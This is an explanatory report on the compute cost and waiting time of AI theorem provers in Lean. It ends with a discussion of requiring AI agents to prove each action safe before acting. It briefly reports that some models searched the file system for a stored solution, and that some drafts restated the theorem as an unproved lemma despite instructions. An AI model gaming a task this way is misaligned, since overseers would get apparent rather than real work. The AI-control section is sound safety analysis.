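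Tsoukalas and colleagues show part of a run on this problem. AlphaProof proved three of four goals but failed on the last, which contained the main difficulty. The agent split that goal into smaller lemmas, and AlphaProof proved all of them within three minutes. The shared database may also have helped, so the example doesn't establish which addition was responsible for the success. Moalla and colleagues attribute their own failures to h1's connection to Lean, so those failures are weak evidence about whether the model could have found the proof.

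With Erdős 125 included, the success rates look like this:

| Attempts per problem | h1 | Nexus, basic | Nexus, full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.8% | 35.7% | 71.7% |
| 3 | 79.7% | 63.4% | – |
| 6 | 82.9% | 76.1% | – |
| 10 | 83.3% | 81.8% | – |

These attempts had different budgets, so the table doesn't rank the systems by compute. It does show the effect of mixing easy and hard problems. If the basic version had a 35.7% chance of solving each problem, ten attempts would solve 98.8% of them instead of 81.8%. h1 solves five of six problems (83.3%), and repeating attempts that all fail on the sixth can't raise that figure.

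### Beyond the end of the curve

Every curve stops at the largest budget researchers tried. Moalla and colleagues ended runs when more spending seemed unreasonable or when Lean failed in ways that h1 couldn't recover from. If a curve is flat at the end, it can therefore mean that the remaining problems are very hard, that their statements are false or that the software broke.

Extending the line by eye can badly underestimate the cost of further proofs. For h1 with GPT-5.5, the cost of an additional proof rose 3.6-fold between the second and third rows of the PutnamBench table. Another 3.6-fold increase would have put the last two proofs at about $220 each, but they cost 13 times that.

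Partial progress within an attempt isn't a reliable guide either. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the highest-rated drafts for a sample of problems that Nexus failed to solve. Many left the whole difficulty in one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, despite instructions not to. Such a draft can appear to be one lemma away from a proof when almost all of the work remains. Others relied on supposedly known results that don't exist.

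A curve also applies only to the kind of statement used to measure it, because the values of p differ between problem sets. In h1, GPT-5.6 Sol proved 90 of 100 advanced algebra problems and 78 of the 100 research conjectures with known solutions. Of 236 targets listed as open, h1 proved eight, two of them after corrections to their statements.

Difficulty is only part of the difference. *CAM-Bench* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evaluations in which success on curated problem sets did not necessarily carry over to research formalisation or to proofs about programs. Its 1,000 problems come from textbooks on optimisation and numerical computing. Many depend on definitions and elementary results that Mathlib doesn't supply ready-made, so a prover may have to establish these before starting on the theorem.

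A pilot on the statements someone needs to prove is better evidence than a curve from another set, but it can miss rare expensive cases. If a prover solves all 100 statements in a random pilot, it could still fail on as many as 3% of the full set at that budget. If each of those failures cost as much as h1's last two PutnamBench proofs, they would add about $88 to the average cost per statement, more than nine times what h1 spent per problem to reach 670 proofs.

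## Ways to spend less on each proof

Someone running a prover can change how much compute it uses when choosing a model, giving it tools, responding to a failed draft and deciding whether to continue. The percentage savings reported for these choices can't be multiplied together, because researchers measured them with different models and problems, and some of the methods remove the same wasted work.

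### The model and its reasoning effort

A model with cheaper tokens can cost more per proof. FATE-X is a set of 100 algebra problems at or beyond the level of PhD qualifying exams. In h1, Moalla and colleagues proved 90 of them with GPT-5.6 Sol at $38 per problem attempted, and 81 with Gemini 3.1 Pro at $113. Each verified proof therefore cost about $42 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $140 with Gemini, even though GPT-5.6 Sol's tokens are more expensive.

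The best choice of model can also depend on the loop. On Putnam100, a 100-problem sample of PutnamBench, Gemini 3 Flash did worse than Claude Opus 4.5 in AxProverBase, which rewrites the whole proof after each round of feedback. In h1, Gemini did better than Opus at the same budget because it used the tools and the cache more efficiently. Users should therefore compare models in the loop they plan to use.

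Many models also have a setting for how much they reason before acting. At low effort, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 89 of the Putnam100 problems in h1 at $20.63 each. At high effort, it solved 99 at $5.34 each. The model used more reasoning tokens per turn at high effort but needed far fewer compilations. According to Moalla and colleagues, AxProverBase's developers likewise found that raising the reasoning allowance from 10,000 to 32,000 tokens helped as much as doubling the number of rounds, and cost less.

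Extra reasoning can be wasted on easy theorems, as it was for DeepSeek's prover when it had only one draft per problem. An effort setting is too high if it lengthens each turn without reducing the number of compilations or solving more problems.

### Tools, edits and context

h1 solved 69 problems on Putnam100 and 63 on FATE-X with its library search, scratch Lean session and tools for inspecting goals and definitions, and 49 on each benchmark without them. The tools largely substitute for one another. Adding back any one search tool or the scratch session recovered most of the gain, and removing any one tool from the full set lost at most four problems.

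Tool output also costs money, because the model rereads it on every later turn until the next summary. h1 limits the two main search tools to six results and most tool replies to 6,000 characters. A model searching for a finished proof instead of useful lemmas is a sign of trouble. Some models used h1's scratch session to search the file system for a stored solution, so the team added a prompt warning that none exists.

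Making small edits instead of rewriting the whole file saves output tokens, the most expensive kind. Output made up 89% of AxProverBase's bill on Putnam100 and 34% of h1's. Rewriting also gives the model more chances to break the file. An invalid library import stopped 42.2% of AxProverBase's failed compilations. h1 avoids this error because its file already imports all of Mathlib.

The discount for cached input applies only while the beginning of the prompt stays the same. On PutnamBench, 79% of h1's input came from the cache with GPT-5.5 but only 55% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. At Gemini's lower price tier, a million input tokens cost about $1.00 on average with a 55% cached share and would cost $0.58 with a 79% share, so an unexpectedly low share is worth investigating.

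A long unbroken record makes the most use of the cache, but it can also make the model less effective. Moalla and colleagues varied the number of turns between h1's summaries and counted the problems solved:

| Turns between summaries | Putnam100, Gemini 3 Flash, $20 cap | FATE-X, Gemini 3.1 Pro, $50 cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 39 |
| 10 | 72 | 65 |
| 200 | 60 | 52 |

Summarising after every turn cost about twice as much per proof as summarising after every ten. With 200 turns between summaries, the cached share rose to 86%, but h1 solved fewer problems than with ten. The best interval probably depends on the model, since GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six IMO 2026 problems at almost the same cost with intervals of 50 and 200 turns.

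The summaries are worth their cost. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, h1 solved 554 PutnamBench problems without summaries at an estimated $1.96 per problem. With summaries, it reached 554 at $0.69 per problem, 65% less, and went on to solve 598.

The detailed instructions that h1 gives its model also help on open problems. In a test on six Erdős problems, one attempt with these instructions did better than six attempts with one-line prompts, with each attempt capped at $150.

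### Repairing a failed draft

After a failed draft, a prover can correct it or write a new one. A repair is the better buy when:

**chance that the repair succeeds ÷ its cost > chance that a new draft succeeds ÷ its cost**

Goedel-Prover-V2 can correct each draft twice, using the failed proof and Lean's error messages. *Pythagoras-Prover* reports that the 32-billion-parameter version solved 57 PutnamBench problems with 32 self-correcting attempts and 43 with 32 single drafts. But an attempt that uses the draft and both corrections generates about 63,800 tokens, 3.5 times as many as the first draft alone. The 32 self-correcting attempts could therefore generate as many tokens as 111 single drafts.

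Extra single drafts might not have matched the gain from self-correction. In a separate test by Li and colleagues, the same model solved 32 problems with 64 drafts each, 38 with 128 and 41 with 256. Quadrupling the drafts added nine solutions, while self-correction added 14. The comparison is rough because the test setups differed.

*Pythagoras-Prover* argues for starting a new proof instead of correcting a failed one, because a correction can inherit an early logical mistake. Its 32-billion-parameter model solved 88 problems with a budget of 1,024 fresh drafts per problem, while Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 86 with 184 self-correcting attempts per problem. The two budgets match in estimated attention compute, but on an unsolved problem the fresh drafts generate about 19.2 million tokens and the self-correcting attempts about 11.7 million. Fresh drafts would therefore cost more for a user who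 pays by the token. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of restarting, because the two models are different.

Li and colleagues trained provers to repair their own mistakes. They paired failed proofs with correct ones and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet explain how to get from one to the other. The trained prover reads only the latest failed draft and its errors, so its input doesn't grow with each repair. At each step, the simplest version of the search randomly either writes a new draft or repairs an earlier failure.

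These are the PutnamBench results for Goedel-Prover-V2-32B with up to 256 samples per problem:

| | Original model, fresh drafts only | Trained model, fresh drafts and repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 41 | 104 |
| Total output tokens | 925 million | 476 million |
| Total input tokens | 54 million | 510 million |
| Output tokens per verified proof | 22.6 million | 4.6 million |
| Input tokens per verified proof | 1.3 million | 4.9 million |

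Repair added about as many input tokens as it saved in output tokens, so it saves money if output costs more than input. If output costs six times as much and nothing is cached, repair cuts the total bill by 40% and the cost per verified proof by 76%. These savings are approximate because the published totals and per-sample averages don't fully agree. More training alone doesn't explain the improvement, since a version trained only on complete proofs solved 44 problems.

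The same method saved nothing on miniF2F. The original and trained models both solved 84.4% of problems with 64 samples, but the trained model used 20% more output and about ten times as much input. Most of these problems are easy to solve with a fresh draft. Of those that took the original model 5 to 64 drafts, fresh drafts solved 77% and repair alone solved 62%. Of those it had failed to solve in 64 drafts, mixing the two solved 18%, repair alone 13%, and fresh drafts alone 11%.

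The type of error can help determine whether to keep repairing a proof. On the hard miniF2F problems, the trained prover fixed 4% of the errors in which Lean couldn't infer a required property and 1.4% of those caused by an unknown name. It fixed only 0.07% of failures of `linarith`, a tactic for linear inequalities. A wrong name is often a local mistake, while a failed inequality may mean that the claim doesn't follow. If the same `linarith` error remains after several repairs, a new draft is probably a better use of compute.

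### Combining a general and a specialised model

Proofs inside a large Lean project often depend on definitions and lemmas elsewhere in its files. General models are better at using this context but misuse tactics more often. Specialised provers write more precise tactics but make less use of the context. Liu, Yu and He (2026), in *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving*, combined GPT-5-mini with DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B in this procedure:

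1. Lean's automatic tactics try the theorem without any model call.
2. Each model writes a draft. If neither passes, GPT-5-mini compares the drafts and their errors and keeps the more promising one.
3. GPT-5-mini repairs that draft. If the repair fails, it compares the old and new versions and again keeps the better one.
4. After several rejected repairs in a row, both models write new drafts.

On theorems from seven real projects, the search used 21.9% fewer model calls than 32 samples from one model. Its success rate was 12.8 percentage points above the average for the two models alone, and about 12 points above the better one. The search cost $1.96 per project, 19% less than the $2.43 for 32 samples from GPT-5-mini. Because it also proved more theorems, its cost per verified proof was about 37% lower.

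Repairs often make a proof worse, so it matters to compare drafts and keep the better one. Even in successful runs, the search rejected half of the proposed repairs. But comparing drafts also takes model calls, which use up most of the money it saves. When Liu and colleagues chose between drafts at random instead, the success rate fell from 59.3% to 57.2%, while the cost rose only from $1.10 to $1.14.

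A prover can save calls by restarting when a run of rejected repairs shows that the search is stuck. Restarting once rejections reached a quarter of the allowed repair rounds solved 60% of a validation set with 24.4 calls per theorem. Restarting after twice as many rejections solved the same share with 27.8 calls. Restarting after a third as many solved only 48% with 30.2 calls, because it discarded drafts that further repairs could have fixed.

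### Deciding when to stop

A fixed limit allows as many attempts at a hopeless lemma as at a nearly finished one. In *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean*, Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the limit with a small controller. Their prover, built at ETH Zurich, splits a theorem into lemmas, proves the theorem assuming the lemmas hold, and then tries to prove the lemmas it used.

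The controller makes its first decision about a target, either the main theorem or a lemma, after two failed drafts:

1. It estimates the cost of another draft, c, as the average number of output tokens in the previous drafts.
2. It estimates the chance that another draft will succeed, q, from the number of tries so far, the similarity of the failed proofs and the share of error messages that are distinct. The estimate comes from a logistic regression, a simple statistical model fitted to earlier runs.
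3. It calculates **q − λc**, where λ is the penalty the user sets for each token.
4. If the result is positive, the prover writes another draft. Otherwise it abandons this set of lemmas and starts with a new one.

Suppose drafts average 10,000 tokens and λ is one millionth. The penalty per draft is 0.01, so the prover continues only if the next draft has more than a 1% chance of success, which is equivalent to spending at most a million tokens per expected success. A larger λ makes it stop sooner.

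The rule looks only one draft ahead. It also gives the same value to every success, even if many other lemmas remain unproved.

Rögnvaldsson and colleagues tested the controller on 43 PutnamBench problems. On average, it used 28.9% less compute than fixed limits at equal solve rates. In one comparison, a fixed limit solved 44.0% of the problems, and the controller solved 43.6% with 28.4% less compute. Compute here means model size multiplied by output tokens, so the saving in dollars could differ.

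Counting failed tries alone saved 13.1%, and the other two signals provided the rest. A controller that knew each target's true chance of success saved 62.0%, but adding 5% random noise to that information reduced the saving to 28.2%. Poor predictions can therefore remove much of the saving. A user can detect them by checking whether drafts given a 2% chance succeed about 2% of the time, and by occasionally continuing with a target the controller would have abandoned.

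The test also included only problems that a larger version of the same prover had already solved. The results on these 43 problems therefore don't show how well the controller would handle false statements or problems far beyond the prover's ability.

### Trying a cheap model first

A cascade gives every problem to a cheap model and passes only those without an accepted proof to a more expensive one.

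Suppose the cheap model costs $0.04 per problem and proves 64%, while the stronger model costs $0.23 per problem. These are the average costs of GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol on ProofBench. If the remaining 36% cost the stronger model no more than its average, the cascade costs:

**$0.04 + 0.36 × $0.23 = $0.12 per problem**

That is 47% less than using the stronger model for every problem. But the problems left for the stronger model probably take more compute than average, because the weaker model has already solved many of the easy ones. On PutnamBench, h1's later proofs likewise took far more compute than its first ones.

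| Cost of a leftover, compared with the stronger model's average | Cascade cost per problem | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| The same | $0.12 | 47% |
| 1.5 times | $0.16 | 29% |
| 2 times | $0.21 | 11% |
| 2.3 times | $0.23 | None |

The saving depends on how much compute the stronger model would have used on the problems that the weaker one solves. In Liu and colleagues' search, automatic tactics found 28% of the proofs without a model call, but the models could have found those proofs in very few calls. The tactics therefore saved much less than 28% of the model calls.

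The cheap model also needs a tight spending cap. In h1, DeepSeek V4 Flash proved 50 of 100 formalised research conjectures with a cap of less than $0.30 per problem. Proving 64 raised the average cost to $4.89 per problem, so the extra 14 proofs cost at least $33 each.

A user can check whether a cascade saves money by running the stronger model on a sample of the problems that the cheap model solved. In the example above, the cascade saves money only if the stronger model's average cost on these problems is more than $0.0625.

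## How long a proof takes to arrive

A cascade that saves money can make the user wait longer. On ProofBench, Vals AI measured an average of 7 minutes 31 seconds per problem for GPT-6 Luna and 4 minutes 45 seconds for GPT-6.1 Sol. Suppose GPT-6 Luna tries every problem first and GPT-6.1 Sol gets only the 36% that GPT-6 Luna fails to prove. If those problems take GPT-6.1 Sol its average time, the average wait is about 9 minutes, nearly twice as long as with GPT-6.1 Sol alone, and it is longer still if they take more time than average. Starting both models together would avoid the delay but lose the saving.

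### Sequential and parallel work

Elapsed time depends on how much of the work has to happen in order. A prover that samples whole proofs can write them all at once, because no sample depends on another. On one PutnamBench problem, 1,024 drafts from Pythagoras-Prover-32B contain about 19 million tokens. At an assumed speed of 100 tokens per second, writing them one after another would take 53 hours. With enough chips to write every draft at that speed simultaneously, the same number of tokens would take at most five minutes, because no draft can exceed 30,000 tokens.

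An agent's hundredth repair has to wait for Lean's response to the ninety-ninth, and extra chips can't change that. The lower limit on the wait is:

**waiting time ≥ (tokens generated in sequence ÷ tokens per second) + time for the checks made in sequence**

The true wait is longer because the model also has to read its input, search the library and sometimes queue for the supplier's machines.

Moalla and colleagues report that h1 with Gemini 3 Flash, run on 51 PutnamBench problems, generated on average 628,000 output tokens over 275 successive calls to the model that writes the proof. At 100 tokens per second, that would take 1 hour 45 minutes. If each call leads to a ten-second check in Lean, the checks add 46 minutes, for a total of about two and a half hours. Doubling the generation speed would cut the total only to 1 hour 38 minutes, because the checks would take just as long.

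Some searches fall between these two cases, such as the random mix of new drafts and repairs that Li and colleagues tested. The expected length of its longest chain of repairs grows only with the logarithm of the number of drafts, so with 256 drafts the longest chain would be roughly a dozen drafts long. The prover could make the random choices in advance and write all the drafts at the same depth together, so it would wait for about a dozen drafts in sequence instead of 256. Their other search uses a trained model to pick promising failures, so it needs results from some drafts before it can choose the next ones.

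### Measured running times

These are average times on ProofBench, including failures:

| Prover | Solved | Average time per problem |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99% | 4m 45s |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99% | 5m 08s |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 5m 48s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 5m 51s |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100% | 7m 58s |
| AlephProver | 100% | 18m 28s |
| Kimi K3 | 87% | 34m 31s |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 70% | 1h 02m |

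A model's cost per problem is a poor guide to its speed. MiMo V2.6 Pro costs almost the same per problem as GPT-6.1 Sol but takes 13 times as long. A model with a short average time may still solve few problems. Mercury 2.5 had the shortest average time on the leaderboard, 3 minutes 22 seconds, but solved only 3% of the problems.

Times on PutnamBench vary far more. Logical Intelligence reports that Aleph's proofs took from 2 minutes 30 seconds to 69 hours 29 minutes, with a mean of 6 hours 9 minutes. The company doesn't say whether these times include earlier failed runs.

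Axiom Math published the time and token count for each of AxiomProver's proofs from the 2025 Putnam:

| Problem | Minutes | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| B3 | 43 | 2.9 million |
| B2 | 65 | 2 million |
| A4 | 107 | 8 million |
| A1 | 110 | 7 million |
| B4 | 112 | 249,000 |
| A3 | 165 | 8 million |
| A2 | 185 | 6 million |
| A6 | 259 | 16 million |
| B1 | 270 | 7 million |
| B5 | 354 | 18 million |
| B6 | 494 | 21 million |
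| A5 | 518 | 9.1 million |

A4 and B4 took about the same time, although A4 used 32 times as many tokens. AxiomProver runs several agents, so its token totals can't be used directly in the waiting-time formula. It solved B4 only after the contest had ended, so the 112 minutes for that problem presumably leave out earlier failed work.

In another test on the 2025 Putnam, h1 with GPT-5.2 was cheaper than Numina-Lean-Agent but slower. It took 9,636 minutes for the 12 problems, an average of more than 13 hours each, while Numina-Lean-Agent took 3,889 minutes on the same statements. Moalla and colleagues suggest that Numina's models may have been faster. With GPT-5.5, h1 took 278 minutes on PutnamBench's versions of the 12 problems.

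On IMO 2026, h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol took 285 minutes for all six problems when it wrote a summary at least every 50 turns, and 160 minutes when it could go up to 200 turns between summaries. The two settings cost nearly the same, so a user who wants proofs sooner would choose the longer interval. AxiomProver took 1,496 minutes. Each total is the sum of the times for the individual problems, so a team that ran the problems in parallel would wait only as long as the slowest one took.

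### Why the slowest proofs matter

Someone who proves thousands of unrelated theorems overnight can plan using the average time per proof, because one slow proof doesn't hold up the others. If a person or program is waiting for one particular proof, the chance that it arrives in time matters more than the average.

h1's results on 23 graduate-level theorems show how much an average can hide. With GPT-5.6 Sol and a four-hour limit, h1 proved 11 of them in an average of 40 minutes. Without the limit, it proved 14 in an average of 1 hour 55 minutes. If the first 11 proofs are the same in both results, the other three took about six and a half hours each. h1 never proved the remaining nine, and a user still waiting after five hours couldn't know whether a proof was coming.

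Both averages also exclude failed runs. If every failed run lasted the full four hours, the average wait over all 23 theorems was 2 hours 24 minutes, compared with 40 minutes for successful runs alone.

The longest successful h1 attempt, by DeepSeek V4 Flash on an algebra problem from FATE-X, ran for 95 hours. The validator accepted the proof in the 546th round, so rounds averaged about ten minutes. The 95 hours exclude any pauses between sessions, so the user may have waited longer.

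A result that depends on several proofs is more likely to be delayed by a slow one. If each of the 18 or so lemmas in an average Aleph proof has an independent 5% chance of being slow, there is a 60% chance that at least one of them is. Proving the lemmas in parallel doesn't remove this delay, because the final proof isn't complete until every lemma is proved.

### Running several attempts at once

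Running several independent attempts in parallel, and stopping them all when the first one succeeds, can shorten the wait when slowness is mostly due to chance. For example, an attempt might have a 90% chance of finishing in five minutes and a 10% chance of taking three hours.

| Attempts at once | Chance of a proof in five minutes | Average wait | Average running time, all attempts combined |
|---|---|---|---|
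| 1 | 90% | 22.5 minutes | 22.5 minutes |
| 2 | 99% | 6.8 minutes | 13.5 minutes |
| 3 | 99.9% | 5.2 minutes | 15.5 minutes |

The second attempt reduces both the wait and the compute. The third shortens the average wait by only a minute and a half and uses more compute, but it makes a three-hour wait one-tenth as likely. The extra compute may be worth using if a long delay would do serious harm.

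This doesn't work when the theorem itself causes the delay. AlephProver failed on one ProofBench problem with limits of $75 and 90 minutes, and failed again each of the three times Vals AI repeated the attempt. With a larger budget, it solved the problem in 69 minutes, so the $75 limit had caused the failures, rather than the time limit or bad luck. In a more extreme case, h1's eleven failed attempts at the theorem about permutation groups ran for 255 hours in total, or about 23 hours each, while MerLean needed 3 hours 12 minutes with the same model.

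A user can find out which case applies by running the prover several times on a few slow problems. If the times vary widely between attempts on the same problem, parallel attempts will help. If every attempt is slow, the prover needs a faster model, a larger budget or a way to divide the problem.

### How long Lean takes to check a proof

Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, timed large batches of checks on 64 parallel Lean workers. On 10,000 proofs from an existing dataset, the 64 workers together returned a result every 0.16 to 0.18 seconds on average, depending on which of two checking systems they ran. A single check therefore took an average of at most 10 to 12 seconds.

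The pool returned a result every 1.2 seconds over about 78,000 requests to check proofs written by three AI provers, or at most 77 seconds per check. The two tests used different machines, so the proofs may not explain the whole difference. Both tests ran on software that keeps Mathlib loaded between checks, and a system that reloads it every time would be slower.

Checking time is often short enough to ignore when a prover writes one long draft at a time. At 100 tokens per second, Pythagoras-Prover takes just over three minutes to write an average PutnamBench draft. A ten-second check adds about 5% to that, but a 77-second check would add 41%.

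Checking takes a larger share of the time in three other situations. One is when an agent checks every small edit. Aleph made an average of 2,538 Lean checks per PutnamBench proof, and as many as 37,061. At ten seconds each, 2,538 checks in sequence would take about seven hours, which is longer than Aleph's average proof time, so its checks must average less than ten seconds or overlap.

Tree search also adds to the wait, because Lean has to run every tactic the model proposes. Wang, Ren and colleagues used 25 CPU cores per GPU for their search.

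The third is parallel sampling with too few processors for the checks. While training an 8-billion-parameter prover, Milikic and colleagues needed about 420 seconds, or 40% of each training step, to check each batch of 1,024 candidate proofs on 64 workers. The GPUs had to wait for the results. If the 1,024 Pythagoras drafts took as long to check, Lean would need seven minutes to check proofs that the model had written in five minutes. A user who needs only one proof could stop at the first success, but would have to check the whole batch if every draft failed.

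### Choosing a timeout

A check can run for a long time if a tactic starts a huge search or calculation, so every prover needs a time limit. Kim and Yun allowed 15 seconds per check during training. Milikic and colleagues set the limit at 60 seconds in their standard training and 180 seconds when evaluating the finished provers. h1 allows 10 minutes for a test snippet and 20 minutes for the full proof file.

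A short limit on checking time rejects some correct proofs. Milikic and colleagues took 870 proofs that had timed out during training and checked them again with a limit of 600 seconds. Lean finished checking 797, and 463 of those were valid. They also trained a prover with a 13-second limit, which cut the time per batch from 420 seconds to 90. This prover solved 59.8% of miniF2F with one sample per problem, compared with 62.4% for the one trained with a 60-second limit.

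With a long time limit on checks, a single bad edit can hold up an agent for many minutes. At 100 tokens per second, a model could write 120,000 tokens in the 20 minutes that h1 allows for one check. If an edit causes a timeout, h1 restarts Lean, restores the previous version of the file and reports this to the model. If Lean keeps failing in the same way after three restarts of the whole run, h1 counts the problem as unsolved. Such timeouts may be why h1 never proved Erdős 125.

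### Predicting Lean's verdict

Milikic and colleagues trained language models to predict whether Lean will accept a proof. One model gives a quick yes or no. If the answer is yes, a second model predicts the goals and errors Lean would return, and the system accepts the proof only if this model predicts no errors. The predictions were right for 87.8% of about 69,000 candidate proofs. One H100 chip handled 3.5 candidates per second, about four times the rate of the 64 Lean workers.

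During training, the predictor and Lean ran at the same time for about 90 seconds per batch. Lean finished about 43% of the checks, and the predictor supplied results for the rest. This shortened each training step from 1,050 to 720 seconds. The resulting prover solved 62.2% of miniF2F problems with one sample per problem, almost as many as a prover trained with Lean alone.

The gain may depend on a shortage of processors. Milikic and colleagues acknowledge that systems like Kimina-Prover, whose developers used 640 processor cores for checking, may benefit less. In their setup, going from 64 to 96 workers raised the checking rate by less than 1%. They think the slowest checks limited the increase, but the workers could also have been competing for the same cores.

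Training can tolerate some wrong verdicts because each one has only a small effect on the model, but a user who needs a verified proof still needs Lean to check it. Late in training, the predictor accepted 28.9% of the invalid proofs it was given. It can still shorten the wait by choosing which drafts Lean checks first. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, Milikic and colleagues looked at groups of drafts that contained at least one valid proof. Checking only the predictor's top-ranked draft found a valid proof in 57.2% of the groups, compared with 47.9% for a draft picked at random.

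## Whether a proof fits the budget of a single AI action

Some AI safety researchers propose requiring an AI system to prove each action safe before taking it. An agent that edits files or makes payments may act every few seconds, while GPT-6.1 Sol takes nearly five minutes on an average ProofBench problem. At that speed, a new proof for every action is impractical for most agents. The proposal becomes practical when one proof covers many actions, or when the statement is simple enough for an automatic solver to prove.

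### From proof-carrying code to proofs for actions

The idea began with ordinary programs. Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, described how a computer can safely run a program from an untrusted supplier:

1. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, which lists the operations a program may perform and the conditions for each one.
2. The supplier's tools go through the program and build a logical formula called the verification condition. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
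3. The supplier finds a proof of the formula and sends it with the program.
4. The owner's computer rebuilds the formula from the program it received and checks the proof against it.
5. The computer then runs the program as often as the owner wants, without further safety checks.

If someone alters the program in transit, the formula usually changes and the proof is no longer valid for it. If the proof is still valid, the altered program is also safe.

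Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, had already tried this on packet filters, small programs that pick out the network messages an application needs. Each filter's proof was checked once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds. The filters then ran ten times faster than equivalent filters in a common system that interpreted them and checked their memory use as they ran.

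The supplier finds the proof once per program, in advance, so a filter that handles a million messages still needs only one proof.

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) extends the idea to the actions of advanced AI. An AI system could be required to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends, even if nobody understands how the system works. Secure hardware inside a drone, a laboratory machine or an AI chip would check the proof and block any action that lacked a valid one. The AI could write the proof but not the checker. The checker can be very small, and one existing checker for general mathematics is 300 lines of Python.

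Proving each action separately is the most demanding version of this proposal. Tegmark and Omohundro expect powerful deployed systems will mostly be verified software, not neural networks. One proof would then cover everything a program does, as it did for the packet filters.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) says that a safety proof for an AI system has to refer to a world model, which describes what could happen after each of the system's outputs, and a safety specification, which defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. It can produce a complete proof or a proven upper limit on the chance of failure.

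Errors in the world model weaken the guarantee as the number of steps grows. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and someone has proved a system safe for n steps according to the model. The system is then safe in reality with probability at least:

**(1 − ε)^n**

If ε is 0.1%, the bound is 90% for 100 steps. It falls to 0.02% for 8,640 steps, which is one day of acting every ten seconds. The true probability may be much higher, but the proof doesn't establish that.

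### What the agent would have to prove

A proof obligation is the formal statement that an agent must prove before it may act. The inference compute needed to prove it depends mainly on the kind of statement.

| Obligation | Example | How to find a proof | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with a fixed rule | A payment is under $500 and goes to an approved supplier | Automatic solver | Choosing rules that cover the real risks |
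| Correctness of a program or configuration | A script never writes outside one folder, whatever its input | Solver, language-model prover, or both | Loops and project-specific definitions |
| A claim about the world | A reply to a user will do no harm | None until people agree on a formal statement | Defining harm and predicting consequences |

For a fixed rule, the system has all the relevant values before it acts, so it only has to compare the amount with the limit and look up the recipient in a list. More complicated rules may need a solver, a program that searches for values that would break a set of logical conditions. According to Tegmark and Omohundro, engineers were routinely using such solvers on chip designs and critical software by 2000. None of this needs a language model, so the prices of language-model provers don't apply.

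A formal proof may be unnecessary for a simple rule, because a trusted program can evaluate the rule directly. A proof is useful when an untrusted program has evaluated the rule and someone wants to check the result independently.

Proofs about programs are harder because they have to cover every possible input. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI system that translates a program from C into Rust. It would have to prove that both versions behave the same way and that the new one is free of certain kinds of security flaws.

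Results on mathematics are only a rough guide to how much compute such proofs need. Logical Intelligence built Aleph to verify code, but it has published detailed costs and times only for Putnam problems. A proof about a program may also depend on definitions from that program's own project, and the search that combined GPT-5-mini with a small DeepSeek prover proved only about 60% of such theorems. An agent with that success rate would have no proof for about 40% of its actions.

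Some program proofs are much easier than contest mathematics. Necula used a very simple automatic prover on packet filters that contained no loops. A loop needs an invariant, a statement that stays true each time the loop repeats, and Necula describes finding invariants as the main difficulty in producing these proofs.

Mathematics benchmarks also consist almost entirely of true statements. But when an action is unsafe and the specification is correct, the statement given to the prover is false, and the prover can use up its whole budget trying to prove it.

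More compute doesn't help prove a claim about the world until someone has written a suitable formal statement of it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague, and that the effect of a chatbot's advice may depend on many facts outside the conversation. A developer could substitute something easier to measure, but a system that optimises for the substitute may satisfy it and still do harm.

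### Objections about the physical world

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to physical events. Engineers used a formal tool to rule out internal faults in the landing software of the Mars rover Perseverance, but they had no proof that the spacecraft would land safely. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of a Mars mission failing to software, so perfect software would leave the other 80%.

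*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that a model can be useful without being exact. For example, if equipment is safe at every temperature below 50 degrees, the safety proof only needs a model that bounds the temperature below 50, not one that predicts it precisely. While the system runs, a monitor compares measurements with the model and switches to a cautious backup controller if they disagree.

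In the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a critic dismissed the idea that anyone could build the models these guarantees depend on without making them too loose to be useful, and argued that monitoring would be pointless if there were a guarantee. The second argument is weak because the guarantee depends on the model, and monitoring tests the model. The first is more serious when an agent deals with people. A heater has known physical limits, but it is hard to set comparable limits on what could follow from an email.

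Whether a proof fits the budget depends heavily on the statement to be proved. For example, Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that DNA synthesis machines should not operate without a proof of safety. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares requiring such a proof to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson notes that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

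A reader of Dickson's essay replied that the actual proposals are narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues, for example, suggest machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Checking a DNA sequence against a list of known pathogens takes little compute, but the machine could still make a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

Software can also cause harm that is hard to specify. In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a commenter imagines a program whose ordinary requests trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database. To rule this out, a proof would have to cover every system the program might contact, including any undiscovered bugs in those systems.

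In the same discussion, Omohundro proposes designing infrastructure so that people can prove it secure. The database owner would prove once that no sequence of requests can break the database, so the agent would not need its own proof. This would also reduce the compute needed for each action. However, he expects a difficult transition, because older systems would remain vulnerable until people replaced them.

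### A test for the budget

Someone who wants to require proofs for an agent's actions can check whether the budget is realistic in six steps:

1. Set the longest time an action can wait, including the time to check the proof.
2. Set the most that the prover may spend on one action, including failed attempts.
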